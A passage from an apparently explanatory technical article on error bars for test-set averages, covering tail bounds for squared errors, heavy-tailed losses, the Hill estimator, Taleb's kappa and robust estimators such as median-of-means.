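| ν = 2, b = 4, textbook form | 0.024 | yes |

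The textbook bound, with ν = 2 and b = 4, also requires the most test inputs for ordinary error bars, because ν² is twice the true variance. For the average to have at most a 1% chance of exceeding the true mean by 10% or more, it requires about 3,700 inputs. Laurent and Massart's bound requires 2,000, and the exact distribution about 1,100.

A tester who doesn't know the distribution of the residuals cannot compute an MGF, but may be able to bound the moments of the squared error. Rinaldo and Podkopaev describe one such bound, the Bernstein condition, which requires E|X − μ|ᵏ to be at most ½ · k! · v · bᵏ⁻² for every integer k ≥ 3, where v is the variance. The factorial allows the moments to grow about as fast as those of an exponential variable. Under this condition, the probability of a gap of t or more is at most exp(−nt²/(2(v + bt))), which covers both regimes in one formula. Squared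 normal errors satisfy the condition with v = 2 and b = 2, and the formula gives 0.0036 for the example.

### An average that is too low, and the root of the average

An average that is too low makes the model look better than it is, and as with rare failures, the tail on that side is lighter. Since the logarithm of the MGF is at most λ² for negative λ, the sub-Gaussian formula with the true variance holds below the mean:

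P(1 − X̄ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt²/4).

If the residuals are normal with mean zero, a tester can bound the true mean squared error without knowing their variance s². Each squared error is s² times a squared standard normal variable, so s² cancels from the ratio of the true mean squared error to the observed average. With 1,000 test inputs and δ = 0.01, the tail bound limits this ratio to 1.16. The limit is 1.11 by the exact chi-squared calculation.

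A tester can drop the assumption of normal residuals when bounding the probability that the average squared error comes out too low. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, discuss an inequality for averages of quantities that are bounded on one side only. For a nonnegative loss X, the probability that the average falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−nt²/(2E[X²])). For squared errors, E[X²] is the fourth moment of the residual, which is 3 for a standard normal one, so the exponent is nt²/6 instead of the nt²/4 that normality gives. The bound also covers residuals with much heavier tails, provided their fourth moment is finite.

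Many reports give the root of the average squared error, which has the same units as the prediction. Taking the root removes the linear regime. Laurent and Massart's bound implies that the root exceeds 1 + u with probability at most exp(−nu²/2) for every u > 0. An average above 4 means a root above 2, so u = 1 and, for n = 10, the bound is exp(−5), or 0.0067. Roch and Johnson prove the same pattern, with an unspecified constant, whenever the residuals are independent and sub-Gaussian with E[Z²] = 1. They use the fact that if a positive number differs from 1 by at least d, its square differs from 1 by at least d and by at least d². For large deviations, the exponent for the average is linear in its deviation, which is at least d², so the exponent for the root is quadratic in d.

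### Correlated residuals

Residuals on related inputs are often correlated. For example, a model that forecasts one day's sales for ten shops may make similar errors on all of them because of the weather. If the residuals are jointly normal, the sum of their squares is still a sum of independent squared normal variables, but with unequal weights, which are the eigenvalues of the residuals' covariance matrix. By Laurent and Massart's lemma, for nonnegative weights aᵢ, the weighted sum exceeds its mean by at least 2√(x · Σaᵢ²) + 2x · max aᵢ with probability at most e^(−x).

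Suppose every pair among the ten residuals has a correlation of 0.5. Then one weight is 5.5 and the other nine are 0.5. The mean of the average squared error is still 1, but the probability that the average exceeds 4 is about 1.1%, more than 600 times the value for independent residuals. The lemma gives a valid bound of 0.23, whereas the bound of 1.1 × 10⁻³ for independent residuals fails here.

The general result for such sums is the Hanson–Wright inequality. For a quadratic expression in n independent standard normal variables with a symmetric matrix A, it limits the probability of exceeding the mean by t to

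exp(−κ · min{t²/‖A‖₂², t/‖A‖}),

where ‖A‖₂² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, ‖A‖ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, and κ is a fixed constant. According to Moshksar, the original statement and a later refinement gave no explicit κ, or at least none that is easy to find. A textbook proof gives 0.125. When no eigenvalue is negative, Laurent and Massart's bound implies 0.134 and Moshksar's implies 0.152. For ten independent residuals, 0.125 reproduces the 0.024 in the table and 0.152 brings it down only to 0.010. Most of the loss comes from squeezing the bound into the form of a minimum.

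### Why squares and products are so common

The calculations so far used normal residuals, but the squared error is sub-exponential whenever the residual is sub-Gaussian. Under the norm definition, a residual Z is sub-Gaussian if E[exp(Z²/K²)] is at most 2 for some K, and a loss X is sub-exponential if E[exp(|X|/K′)] is at most 2 for some K′. With X = Z² and K′ = K², the two conditions are the same, so a variable is sub-Gaussian exactly when its square is sub-exponential, as Roch and Johnson note.

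The equivalence also means that the squared error is not sub-exponential if the residual's tail is heavier than a normal one. Suppose the residuals have a Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential, scaled to variance 1. The mean squared error is still 1, but a single squared error exceeds x with probability exp(−√(2x)), so it is heavy-tailed. One squared error above 40 is enough to push the average of ten above 4, and among ten Laplace residuals this happens with probability 0.0013. This probability is already higher than the 0.0011 from Laurent and Massart's bound, which is valid only for normal residuals. A few mislabelled inputs in a test set can have the same effect.

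Products behave like squares. For any two numbers x and y, |xy| is at most x²/2 + y²/2. If X and Y are sub-Gaussian, scaled so that E[exp(X²)] and E[exp(Y²)] are both at most 2, then

E[exp(|XY|)] ≤ E[exp(X²/2) · exp(Y²/2)] ≤ ½ · (E[exp(X²)] + E[exp(Y²)]) ≤ 2,

so the product is sub-exponential. The argument does not need X and Y to be independent. It covers sample covariances, which average products of two measurements, and the inner products of random vectors. It stops at two factors, since the product of three independent normal variables is already heavy-tailed.

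The bound for averages of squares also has uses beyond regression errors. Duchi uses it with ν = 2 and b = 4 to prove the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which says that a random projection can compress a set of long vectors into n coordinates while nearly preserving all the distances between them. The projected squared distance between two vectors is the original squared distance times an average of n squared normal variables. With 10,000 vectors there are about 50 million pairs, and the error bar has to hold for all of them at once. The bound guarantees that every squared distance stays within 10% with 99% probability when n is about 18,400, while Laurent and Massart's bound guarantees this with about 10,100. The number of coordinates grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

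### From averages to general functions

McDiarmid's inequality is the standard tool for bounding sample quantities that are not averages, such as the largest gap between test loss and true loss over a family of models, or the length of a sum of vectors. It requires a fixed limit cₖ on how much the quantity can change when only the kth input changes. The probability that the quantity exceeds its mean by at least t is then at most exp(−2t²/Σcₖ²). Squared normal errors are unbounded, so no such limit exists, and the inequality does not apply even to their average.

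Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Concentration inequalities under sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential conditions*, replace the fixed limit with a condition on tails. They hold all inputs but the k-th fixed, let the k-th vary at random, and measure how far the result f strays from its mean. Their sub-exponential norm of this variation is the largest value, over all p ≥ 1, of the p-th root of its p-th absolute moment divided by p. If M is the largest such norm for any single input, and V is the largest value that the sum of the squared norms can take, then

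P(f − E[f] > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(4e²V + 2eMt)).

V governs the quadratic regime and M the linear one. A companion result for sub-Gaussian variations has only the quadratic regime.

The usual Chernoff step fails for a general f because its MGF does not split into n factors. Maurer and Pontil instead use entropy, which here measures how far the distribution of the inputs shifts when outcomes with a large f get extra weight. The entropy of f is at most an average of the summed entropies of its one-input variations. Bounding these variations therefore bounds the entropy of f, and integrating that entropy gives the logarithm of the MGF.

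The formula is general, so its constants are looser. For the average of ten squared errors, where the norm of a single centred error is 0.97, it gives a bound of 0.13 on the probability of exceeding 4, while the textbook bound for averages gives 0.024.

The more serious limitation is that V and M must hold for every setting of the other inputs. Consider f = X₁X₂ with two independent standard normal inputs. When X₂ is fixed at x₂, the variation in f due to X₁ has a norm proportional to |x₂|, which has no upper limit. V is therefore infinite and the theorem gives no bound, although the product is sub-exponential.

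The training error of a linear regression has the same problem. Changing one target value moves the sum of squared training errors at a rate proportional to the residual at that point, which can grow without limit as the other targets change. But if the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus independent standard normal noise, the sum of squared training errors of a model with d fitted coefficients is chi-squared with n − d degrees of freedom, so Laurent and Massart's bound applies directly.

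Maurer and Pontil's regression result avoids the problem by restricting the loss. It allows unbounded inputs and targets, but the loss can change by at most one unit when the prediction changes by one unit, as with the absolute error. The squared error violates this condition because its slope grows with the residual. They do cover one squared loss, the reconstruction error in principal component analysis, which projects data onto a few directions. This loss is linear in the products of the data's coordinates, so they can treat the problem as an average of sub-exponential vectors.

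Eshima and colleagues point out that the uniform sub-exponential assumptions imply a limit on the variance of f in each input that does not depend on the other inputs. They describe later work by Li and Liu (2023) that requires only a finite average of these variances, together with extra assumptions on the tails and on how the inputs interact. *Concentration Inequalities for Stochastic Optimization of Unbounded Objective Functions* (2025) instead lets the limit on the effect of one input depend on the rest of the sample. Maurer and Pontil's fixed limits are too strict for its main application, denoising score matching, which is a squared-error objective for training generative models.

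## Losses with a power-law tail

Heavy-tailed losses satisfy neither the sub-Gaussian nor the sub-exponential condition, and the most important of them are losses with a power-law tail. For example, a Pareto loss with scale 1 and exponent 3 has P(X > x) = x⁻³ for every x ≥ 1, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. Suppose a tester averages n = 1,000 independent losses from this distribution and wants the probability that the average reaches 2, which is 0.5 above the true mean.

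The actual probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁶. If the tester puts the true variance into the sub-Gaussian formula, as the central limit theorem might suggest here and for squared errors, the result is exp(−1000 · 0.5²/(2 · 0.75)), or about 10⁻⁷². This is too small by more than 60 orders of magnitude.

### Sub-Weibull losses and what lies beyond them

Between the sub-exponential losses and the power laws lies a family with intermediate tails. A loss is sub-Weibull with parameter θ if, for some constant K,

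P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−(t/K)^θ) for every t ≥ 0.

Setting θ = 2 gives the sub-Gaussian tail bound and θ = 1 the sub-exponential one, while θ below 1 allows heavy tails. *Sharper Sub-Weibull Concentrations* (2021) uses this convention. Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-Weibull distributions*, write θ for the reciprocal, so in their paper a larger θ means a heavier tail. In the convention used above, they prove that the tail bound is equivalent to each of two other conditions, up to the value of K:

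- the p-th root of E|X|ᵖ is at most K · p^(1/θ) for every p ≥ 1;
- E[exp((|X|/K)^θ)] is at most 2.

They also show that when variables are multiplied, the reciprocals of their θ values add. The product of three sub-Gaussian factors therefore has θ = 2/3, and a squared Laplace residual has θ = 1/2. Vladimirova and colleagues study neural networks whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. Each layer multiplies its inputs by new weights, and a unit in layer ℓ is sub-Weibull with θ = 2/ℓ. The first layer is sub-Gaussian, and from the third layer on the tails can be heavy.

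A log-normal loss X is the exponential of a normal variable with mean m and variance s². The p-th root of E[Xᵖ] is exp(m + ps²/2), which grows faster than any power of p, so X is not sub-Weibull for any θ, although all its moments are finite. Pareto losses have even heavier tails, since their moments of order α and above are infinite.

These differences matter even when the mean and variance are the same. If losses are log-normal with mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, the average of 1,000 losses has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵ of being at least 0.5 above the true mean. This is far higher than the sub-Gaussian formula gives and far lower than the Pareto figure.

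The tester needs a bound on the average loss that improves with n, and a tail condition on one loss does not give this by itself. Vladimirova and colleagues use the moment condition to show that the average exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most exp(−(t/K)^θ) for t above K. This bound does not contain n, so it is the same for a million losses as for ten. To get a bound that improves with n, we need to consider how a large average arises.

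### One big loss

For the average of 1,000 Pareto losses to reach 2, their sum must be 500 above its expected value of 1,500. One loss of about 501.5 is enough if the other 999 add up to roughly their expected value. A given loss is at least that large with probability 501.5⁻³, about one in 126 million. Any of the 1,000 losses could be the large one, so the probability that at least one is that large is about 1000 · 501.5⁻³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶.

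Two losses of 250 would also be enough, but the probability that at least two losses exceed 250 is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 4,000 times smaller. The same comparison applies to stretched-exponential tails. If P(X > x) is close to exp(−x^θ), a single loss of size x has exponent x^θ, and two losses of size x/2 have a combined exponent of 2^(1−θ)x^θ. For θ below 1, the single loss is more likely. For θ above 1, the two smaller losses are more likely, and a high total is most likely to come from every loss being a little too large. An exponential tail, with θ = 1, is the boundary between the two cases.

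In symbols, the single-big-loss principle is

P(X̄ − μ > t) ≈ n · P(X − μ > nt) for large enough nt.

Denisov, Dieker and Shneer (2008), in *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality*, explain when the approximation is good. A combination of moderately large losses must be much less likely than one huge loss, and the ordinary fluctuation of the other losses must hardly affect how large the huge one has to be. In the Pareto example, the other 999 losses fluctuate by about 27 in total, and lowering the threshold of 501.5 by 27 raises the single-loss probability by only 18%.

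With lighter tails, the single-loss probability is more sensitive to fluctuations in the sum, so the principle is accurate only for larger deviations. For example, the sum of 1,000 squared Laplace errors with mean 1 fluctuates by about 71, and lowering a threshold of 500 by that much raises the single-loss probability tenfold. Log-normal losses fall between this case and a power law. Denisov and colleagues show that, for the principle to hold, a log-normal sum has to exceed its mean by much more than √n · ln n, whereas for a power law a suitable multiple of √(n ln n) is enough.

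Cline and Hsing (2022), in *Large Deviation Probabilities for Sums of Random Variables*, prove that for every loss in the heavy-tailed class that actuaries call subexponential, the approximation holds beyond some threshold that depends on n. If the exponent α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the normal approximation never applies, but the principle still holds. Pinelis (2021), in *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand*, states it precisely for these exponents.

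Capping each loss can increase the number of large losses needed to produce a bad average. Chong and Borovkov (2025) study this case in *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables* because some insurers buy contracts under which a reinsurer pays any monthly claims above a fixed amount. If a contract caps each Pareto loss at about 200, raising the sum by 500 takes three large losses instead of one, and their formula gives a probability of the order of 10⁻¹¹. The cap barely changes the mean or the variance, but it makes the bad average nearly a million times rarer, though still far more likely than the sub-Gaussian formula gives.

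### Where the normal approximation stops holding

Near the mean, the Pareto average does behave like a normal variable. Chong and Borovkov set out a formula that covers the whole range for power laws with α above 2 and variance σ². The probability that the average exceeds μ by more than t is close to the sum of the normal tail probability and the single-loss probability, n · P(X − μ > nt). The normal part dominates for small t, and the single loss takes over just beyond

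t = √((α − 2)σ² ln n/n).

For the example this is 0.072, or 2.6 standard errors, where a standard error is σ/√n.

| Average too high by | Standard errors | Normal tail | One big loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| 0.08 | 2.9 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 |
| 0.10 | 3.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.20 | 7.3 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.50 | 18 | 10⁻⁷⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The boundary up to which the normal approximation is reliable moves out very slowly as the number of losses grows. With α = 3, it is 3.7 standard errors at a million losses, and trusting the approximation at a probability ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many losses.

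An error bar at moderate δ is therefore reasonable, and one at very small δ is not. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the sub-Gaussian formula with the true variance gives a bar of 0.14, but one big loss pushes the average beyond that with probability 3 × 10⁻⁴, 300 times more often than δ allows. Setting the single-loss probability equal to δ gives a bar of about

(n/δ)^(1/α)/n,

which is 1.0 in this example. The bar grows like a power of 1/δ instead of its logarithm. Going from one in a million to one in a billion makes it ten times wider, while the sub-Gaussian formula widens it by only 22%. Eshima and colleagues note that other estimators of the mean can have sub-Gaussian error bars when only the variance is finite; median-of-means is one of them.

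### Cutting the losses at a threshold

The approximations above hold in the limit of large n. To get a bound that holds at a fixed n, Bakhshizadeh, Maleki and de la Peña (2020), in *Sharp Concentration Results for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, treat the one big loss separately from the rest. Their starting point is a function I that limits the tail:

P(X > x) ≤ exp(−I(x)).

For a stretched-exponential tail I(x) is a·x^θ with θ at most 1, and for a power law it is γ ln x.

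The proof begins by choosing a cut L. Let X^L equal X if X is at most L and 0 otherwise. If no loss exceeds L, the cut changes nothing. The average can therefore be too high only if the average of the cut losses is too high or if at least one loss exceeds L:

P(X̄ − μ > t) ≤ P(average of the X^L − μ > t) + P(some Xᵢ > L).

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the last term is at most n · exp(−I(L)).

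A cut loss has an upper limit, so its MGF is finite for positive λ and the Chernoff step works again. Bakhshizadeh and colleagues expand the exponential to second order around the mean. The first-order term is at most zero, since replacing large losses by 0 can only lower the mean, and they drop it. This leaves

ln E[exp(λ(X^L − μ))] ≤ wλ²/2,

where w is a modified variance. It is the expected value of (X^L − μ)², except that values above the mean carry an extra weight of exp(λ(X^L − μ)). Combining the two parts gives

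P(X̄ − μ > t) ≤ exp(−n(λt − wλ²/2)) + n · exp(−I(L)).

The remaining step is to choose λ and L. A larger λ makes the first term smaller as long as w does not grow too much, but the weight exp(λx) grows quickly with x. Bakhshizadeh and colleagues set λ = βI(L)/L with β between 0 and 1. If I(x)/x does not increase with x, the weight at any x up to L is then at most exp(βI(x)), while the probability of a loss above x is at most exp(−I(x)). The tail probability still falls faster than the weight grows, so w need not be much larger than the variance.

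For large t they cut at L = nt, the size at which one loss could cause the whole excess. Let t* be the largest t for which t is at most βwI(nt)/(nt). Their theorem then has two regions:

- for t ≥ t*, the probability is at most exp(−ηβI(nt)) + n · exp(−I(nt)), where η lies between 1/2 and 1;
- for t < t*, it is at most exp(−nt²/(2w)) + n · exp(−nt*²/(βw)).

In the lower region, the leading term has the form of the sub-Gaussian bound, with w in place of the variance proxy. In the upper region, n · exp(−I(nt)) is the union bound on the probability that at least one of the n losses exceeds nt.

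For a stretched-exponential tail, w approaches the true variance σ² as nt grows, and β can be as close to 1 as one likes. The switch point is then approximately

t* = (aσ²)^(1/(2−θ)) · n^(−(1−θ)/(2−θ)).

When θ = 1, the switch comes at a fixed distance from the mean, as under the sub-exponential condition. As θ falls towards 0, the exponent of n approaches −1/2, so the normal region shrinks to little more than a few standard errors. Squared Laplace errors have a = √2, θ = 1/2 and σ² = 5. For an average of 1,000 such losses, the switch comes at about 0.37 above the mean, or five standard errors.

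For a power law, the product of tail and weight is a power of x, and w stays bounded as L grows only if β is below 1 − 2/γ. The theorem requires γ above 2 because the variance is infinite otherwise. The theorem's upper region begins at a distance of order √(ln n/n) above the mean, which matches the boundary of the normal approximation. Bakhshizadeh and colleagues show that, for fixed t, the logarithms of the bound and the single-loss probability agree to leading order as n grows.

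At n = 1,000 the constants still matter. For the Pareto example, cutting at L = nt = 500 and choosing the best λ, about 0.0175, gives a bound of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of this comes from the Chernoff term, because losses near 500 make w large unless λ is small. Cutting at 300 allows λ = 0.027, which reduces the Chernoff term to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The union bound rises to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ because it now includes losses between 300 and 500, which could not cause the excess alone. The total is 5 × 10⁻⁵, about six times the single-loss probability.

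### The Fuk–Nagaev inequality

The idea of cutting the losses and bounding the two parts separately dates from the 1970s. Fuk and Nagaev published an inequality of this kind in 1971, and Nagaev (1979), in *Large Deviations of Sums of Independent Random Variables*, surveyed the many variants and compared them with precise asymptotic results. The inequality uses moments instead of a tail function. *Exact Moderate and Large Deviations for Linear Processes* (2011) states a version with explicit constants for losses cut at a level y. Adding the union bound for losses above y, and choosing y = qnt/(q + 2), gives for any q ≥ 2

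P(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ n · E[(X − μ)₊^q] · ((1 + 2/q)/(nt))^q + exp(−2nt²/((q + 2)²e^q σ²)),

where (X − μ)₊ is X − μ when positive and 0 otherwise. The power term covers the big loss and the exponential term covers the accumulation of small ones.

The exponential term is much weaker than a normal tail because it multiplies σ² by at least 59, while the sub-Gaussian formula multiplies it by 2. For the Pareto example with q = 2, the inequality gives a bound of 0.014, which is worse than Chebyshev's 0.003. It does better than Chebyshev in larger samples. With 100,000 losses and q = 2.5, it gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ and Chebyshev gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, though the probability of a single big loss is only 8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

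| Method | Value for P(X̄ ≥ 2), n = 1,000 | Valid upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian formula with σ² = 0.75 | 10⁻⁷² | no |
| One big loss | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | approximation |
| Truncation, cut at 300 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | yes |
| Truncation, cut at 500 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | yes |
| Chebyshev | 0.003 | yes |
| Fuk–Nagaev, q = 2 | 0.014 | yes |

Bakhshizadeh and colleagues find Nagaev's inequalities hard to use because the inequalities leave the cut and the moments unspecified. They consider their own theorem less general but easier to apply. According to *Concentration and moment inequalities for heavy-tailed random matrices* (2024), later authors sharpened the constants in Nagaev's inequalities and extended them to martingales, which are sums whose terms may depend on earlier ones but have mean zero given the past. *Fuk-Nagaev inequality in smooth Banach spaces* (2025) uses such an extension to derive a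 McDiarmid-type inequality for heavy-tailed inputs, which Maurer and Pontil's versions do not cover.

### How a sample misleads about its own tail

All of these bounds assume that the tester knows the tail or some moments. Both are hard to estimate from a sample, because the rare, very large losses that affect them most are usually missing from it.

The average is more often too low than too high. A single Pareto loss with exponent 3 falls below its mean of 1.5 about 70% of the time. For an average of 1,000 such losses, this drops to about 52%, so the imbalance nearly disappears. With an exponent α between 1 and 2, the imbalance persists however large n is. The probability that the average falls below the mean tends to 1/α as n grows, which is about 67% for α = 1.5 and 91% for α = 1.1. A few samples give an average far above the mean.

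The average is rarely far too low, however, if losses cannot be negative. Eshima and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Aminian that extends the one-sided bound used above for squared errors to losses with infinite variance. If E[X^r] is finite for some r between 1 and 2, the average falls short of its mean by t or more with probability at most

exp(−((r − 1)/r) · n · t^(r/(r−1)) / (E[X^r])^(1/(r−1))).

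When losses have a heavy tail, their average is often slightly below the expected loss but rarely far below it. No exponential bound holds for the probability that the average is far above it.

The estimated variance has a worse problem. Squaring halves the exponent of a power law, so the squared deviations of the Pareto loss have a tail with exponent 1.5 and infinite variance. By the 1/α rule, the sample variance is too small in about two thirds of large samples. Losses above 10 account for a third of the true variance of 0.75, but a sample of 1,000 contains only one such loss on average. In the 37% of samples that contain none, the estimated variance averages 0.49. An error bar based on that value is 19% too narrow, apart from any error in the normal approximation. A single loss of 500 raises the estimated variance to about 250, so the tester sees the risk in the estimate only after a very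 large loss has occurred.

### The Hill estimator and the Q–Q plot

Bruce Hill's 1975 estimator is a standard tool for estimating the exponent α directly from the tail. The tester sorts the losses from largest to smallest, chooses a number k, and computes the average of ln(X₍ᵢ₎/X₍ₖ₊₁₎) over the k largest losses, where X₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest. The estimate of α is 1 divided by this average. The estimator works because, for a Pareto loss above a threshold u, ln(X/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

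The standard error of the estimated exponent is about α/√k, where α is the true exponent and k is the number of largest losses used. With the top 50 of 1,000 Pareto losses and a true exponent of 3, that is 0.42, so the estimate could easily be 2.4 or 3.8. A larger k reduces this error but includes losses from the middle of the distribution, where a power law may no longer fit. Adding a constant to every loss also changes the estimate, although it leaves the true exponent unchanged.

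The estimator returns a number even when no exponent exists. For a large sample of log-normal losses with s = 1, the estimate is about 2.4 from the top 5% of losses, 3.0 from the top 1% and 3.6 from the top 0.1%. Every moment of this distribution is finite, but a tester who looked only at the top 5% would conclude that the third moment is infinite. A plot of the estimate against k can reveal this drift, but a sample of 1,000 has only one loss in its top 0.1%.

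A quantile–quantile (Q–Q) plot compares the whole sample with a reference distribution by plotting each sorted loss against the reference distribution's quantile at the same rank. If the distribution fits, the points lie close to a straight line. If the sample has a heavier upper tail, they bend upwards at the right. To check for a power law, the tester plots the logarithms of the losses against the quantiles of a standard exponential distribution. Pareto losses then fall close to a straight line with slope 1/α.

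The plot is useful for ruling out a normal distribution, because the largest of 1,000 Pareto losses is typically about 11 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 1,000 normal losses is a little over 3. It is much less useful for choosing between heavy-tailed candidates, because only the few points at the far right would separate them, and those points are the noisiest. In 90% of samples, the largest of 1,000 Pareto losses lies between 7 and 27, so judging by eye whether the last few points depart from a line is unreliable.

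Neither tool gives information about the part of the tail that causes the bad averages. For the average to be 0.5 too high, some loss must exceed about 500, and the chance that a given loss does so is one in 126 million. The tester can only assume that the fitted tail keeps the same form beyond the largest observed loss.

### Taleb's measure of sample size

Another approach asks how many heavy-tailed losses carry as much information as a given number of normal ones. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure called κ (kappa), which he also presents in his book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). Let M(n) be the expected absolute distance between the sum of n losses and its mean. Then

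κ = 2 − ln n / ln(M(n)/M(1)).

M(n) is finite whenever the mean is, even if the variance is infinite. For normal losses, M(n) grows like √n and κ is 0. If M(n) grew like n, averaging would not reduce the error and κ would be 1. Taleb treats any κ above 0.15 as a sign that the normal approximation is unreliable.

For sums of 100 losses, he finds a κ of 0.28 for the Pareto distribution with exponent 3 and 0.16 for the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and has the same tail exponent. So the exponent alone does not determine how fast an average converges. He puts κ between 0.3 and 0.7 for single stocks and at about 0.2 for the S&P 500 index.

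Taleb then converts κ into sample sizes. He reports that a tester needs 120 observations from the Student distribution, or 543 from the Pareto, to match the average of 30 normal observations. For a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.14, which he associates with the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, he says the tester needs more than 10⁹ times as many observations as for the normal.

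These sample sizes do not follow from his own definition, which asks when the expected absolute error of the heavy-tailed average falls to that of the normal average, with M(1) the same for both. By the definition of κ, the error of an average of n losses is M(1) · n^(1/(2−κ) − 1). Setting this equal to M(1)/√N, the error for N normal observations, gives

n = N^((2−κ)/(2−2κ)),

whereas Taleb uses N^(1/(1−κ)). The corrected requirement is 44 Student observations or about 60 Pareto ones. His own table confirms that 543 is too many: a κ of 0.28 at n = 100 means that 100 Pareto losses already have a smaller expected error than 30 normal observations. For the exponent of 1.14, the corrected figure is of the order of a million observations.

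With a finite variance, the penalty levels off as the sample grows. The ratio of sample sizes then depends only on how the variance compares with M(1), and it tends to 1.6 for the Student distribution and 2.4 for the Pareto. Taleb points out that κ falls towards zero only like 1/ln n, and he takes this as evidence that such averages become normal extremely slowly. But κ would fall this slowly even if every average of two or more losses were exactly normal, because it compares M(n) with M(1), and the effect of a constant factor in their ratio fades only at that rate.

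A more basic objection is that κ describes the typical error, which a one-in-a-million event barely affects. If Pareto and normal losses have the same variance, a tester needs about 18,000 Pareto losses at δ = 10⁻⁶ to get an error bar as narrow as the one the sub-Gaussian formula gives for 1,000 normal losses. At δ = 10⁻⁹, the tester needs about 430,000.

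## Replacing the sample average when losses are heavy-tailed

The sample average has wide error bars when losses are heavy-tailed, but a tester can combine the same losses in other ways. Over the past 15 years or so, many statisticians have argued for changing the estimator and assuming only that the variance σ² is finite. For very small δ, the best of these estimators have error bars almost as narrow as those of an average of normal losses, however heavy the tail. Their two main drawbacks are that the tester must choose δ in advance and that the width of the error bar depends on σ, which the tester may not be able to estimate from the sample. Error bars in this section are two-sided unless stated otherwise.

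### The sample average cannot do better than Chebyshev

Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, shows that the sample average's Chebyshev bar of σ/√(nδ), or 1/√δ standard errors, is almost exactly right for the worst finite-variance distribution. For given n and δ, take a loss that equals s or −s with probability δ/(2n) each and is otherwise 0, where s = σ√(n/δ). Its variance is σ². If exactly one of the n losses is nonzero, the average is off by s/n = σ/√(nδ), the full Chebyshev bar. This happens with probability δ(1 − δ/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is within 1% of δ when δ = 0.01.

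With 1,000 losses and δ = 10⁻⁶, the rare value is about 31,600σ and has a probability of one in a billion per loss. This worst-case distribution changes with n and δ. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the central limit theorem makes the average's error approximately Gaussian as n grows, and Catoni suggests that this may be why the weakness went unnoticed for so long. The usual measure of quality, mean squared error, doesn't reveal the weakness either, because the average has a mean squared error of σ²/n for every distribution with variance σ².

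A stronger moment assumption helps only for moderate δ. The kurtosis κ is E[(X − μ)⁴]/σ⁴, which is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for an exponential one. If κ is bounded, a loss can lie a distance s from the mean with probability at most κσ⁴/s⁴. One loss shifts the average by t if s = nt, and setting its probability equal to δ/n gives

t = (κ/(nδ))^(1/4) · σ/√n.

Catoni proves upper and lower bounds that agree with this expression, up to a factor close to 1, when δ is far below 1/n. When δ is well above 1/n, the average behaves much as it would for normal losses. As δ falls below 1/n, the bar starts to grow like a power of 1/δ. With 1,000 losses, the bar for some distribution with a kurtosis of 9 must be at least 8 standard errors at δ = 10⁻⁶ and at least 50 at δ = 10⁻⁹, compared with 4.9 and 6.1 for normal losses. Exponential losses have the same kurtosis but much narrower bars, so a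 kurtosis bound alone can't justify a sub-Gaussian bar at very small δ.

### Median-of-means

The simplest replacement takes three steps:

1. Split the n losses into k blocks of m = n/k losses each.
2. Average the losses within each block.
3. Report the median of the k block averages.

One very large loss distorts the average of its own block but hardly changes the median of the block averages. In *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) trace the idea to several authors, including the optimization researchers Nemirovsky and Yudin, and give a short proof of its error bound.

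A block average has variance σ²/m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. Call such a block bad. The median can miss μ by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half the blocks are bad. The blocks are independent, so the number of bad ones behaves at worst like the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. For half the blocks to be bad, the share of heads must exceed its expected value by 1/4. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to this yes-or-no count, bounds the probability by

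exp(−2k · (1/4)²) = exp(−k/8).

Choosing k = 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up, makes this at most δ. Since m = n/k, the error bar 2σ/√m becomes

σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n).

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality only at a failure probability of 1/4, where the inequality is not very loose. It handles small δ by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the number of bad blocks, which is bounded, so this step needs no assumption about the tails of the losses.

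At δ = 0.01, the median-of-means error bar is 12 standard errors, slightly wider than the 10 that Chebyshev's inequality gives for the sample average. At δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 21, compared with 1,000 for Chebyshev. Median-of-means has the better guarantee once δ falls below about 0.006. For 1,000 Pareto losses with exponent 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the median-of-means bar is 0.58, while the sample average needs a bar of about 1.0, even though the 0.58 is valid for every distribution with the same variance.

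Median-of-means is less precise than the average when the tail is light. Lugosi and Mendelson report that its variance approaches π/2 times that of the average if the third moment is finite and the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n. The tester then needs about 57% more losses for the same typical error.

### Catoni's estimator, the trimmed mean and the optimal constant

The sample average is the number y that solves Σ(Xᵢ − y) = 0, so a loss pulls on it in proportion to its distance from y. Catoni's estimator solves Σψ(a(Xᵢ − y)) = 0 instead, where a is a positive scale and

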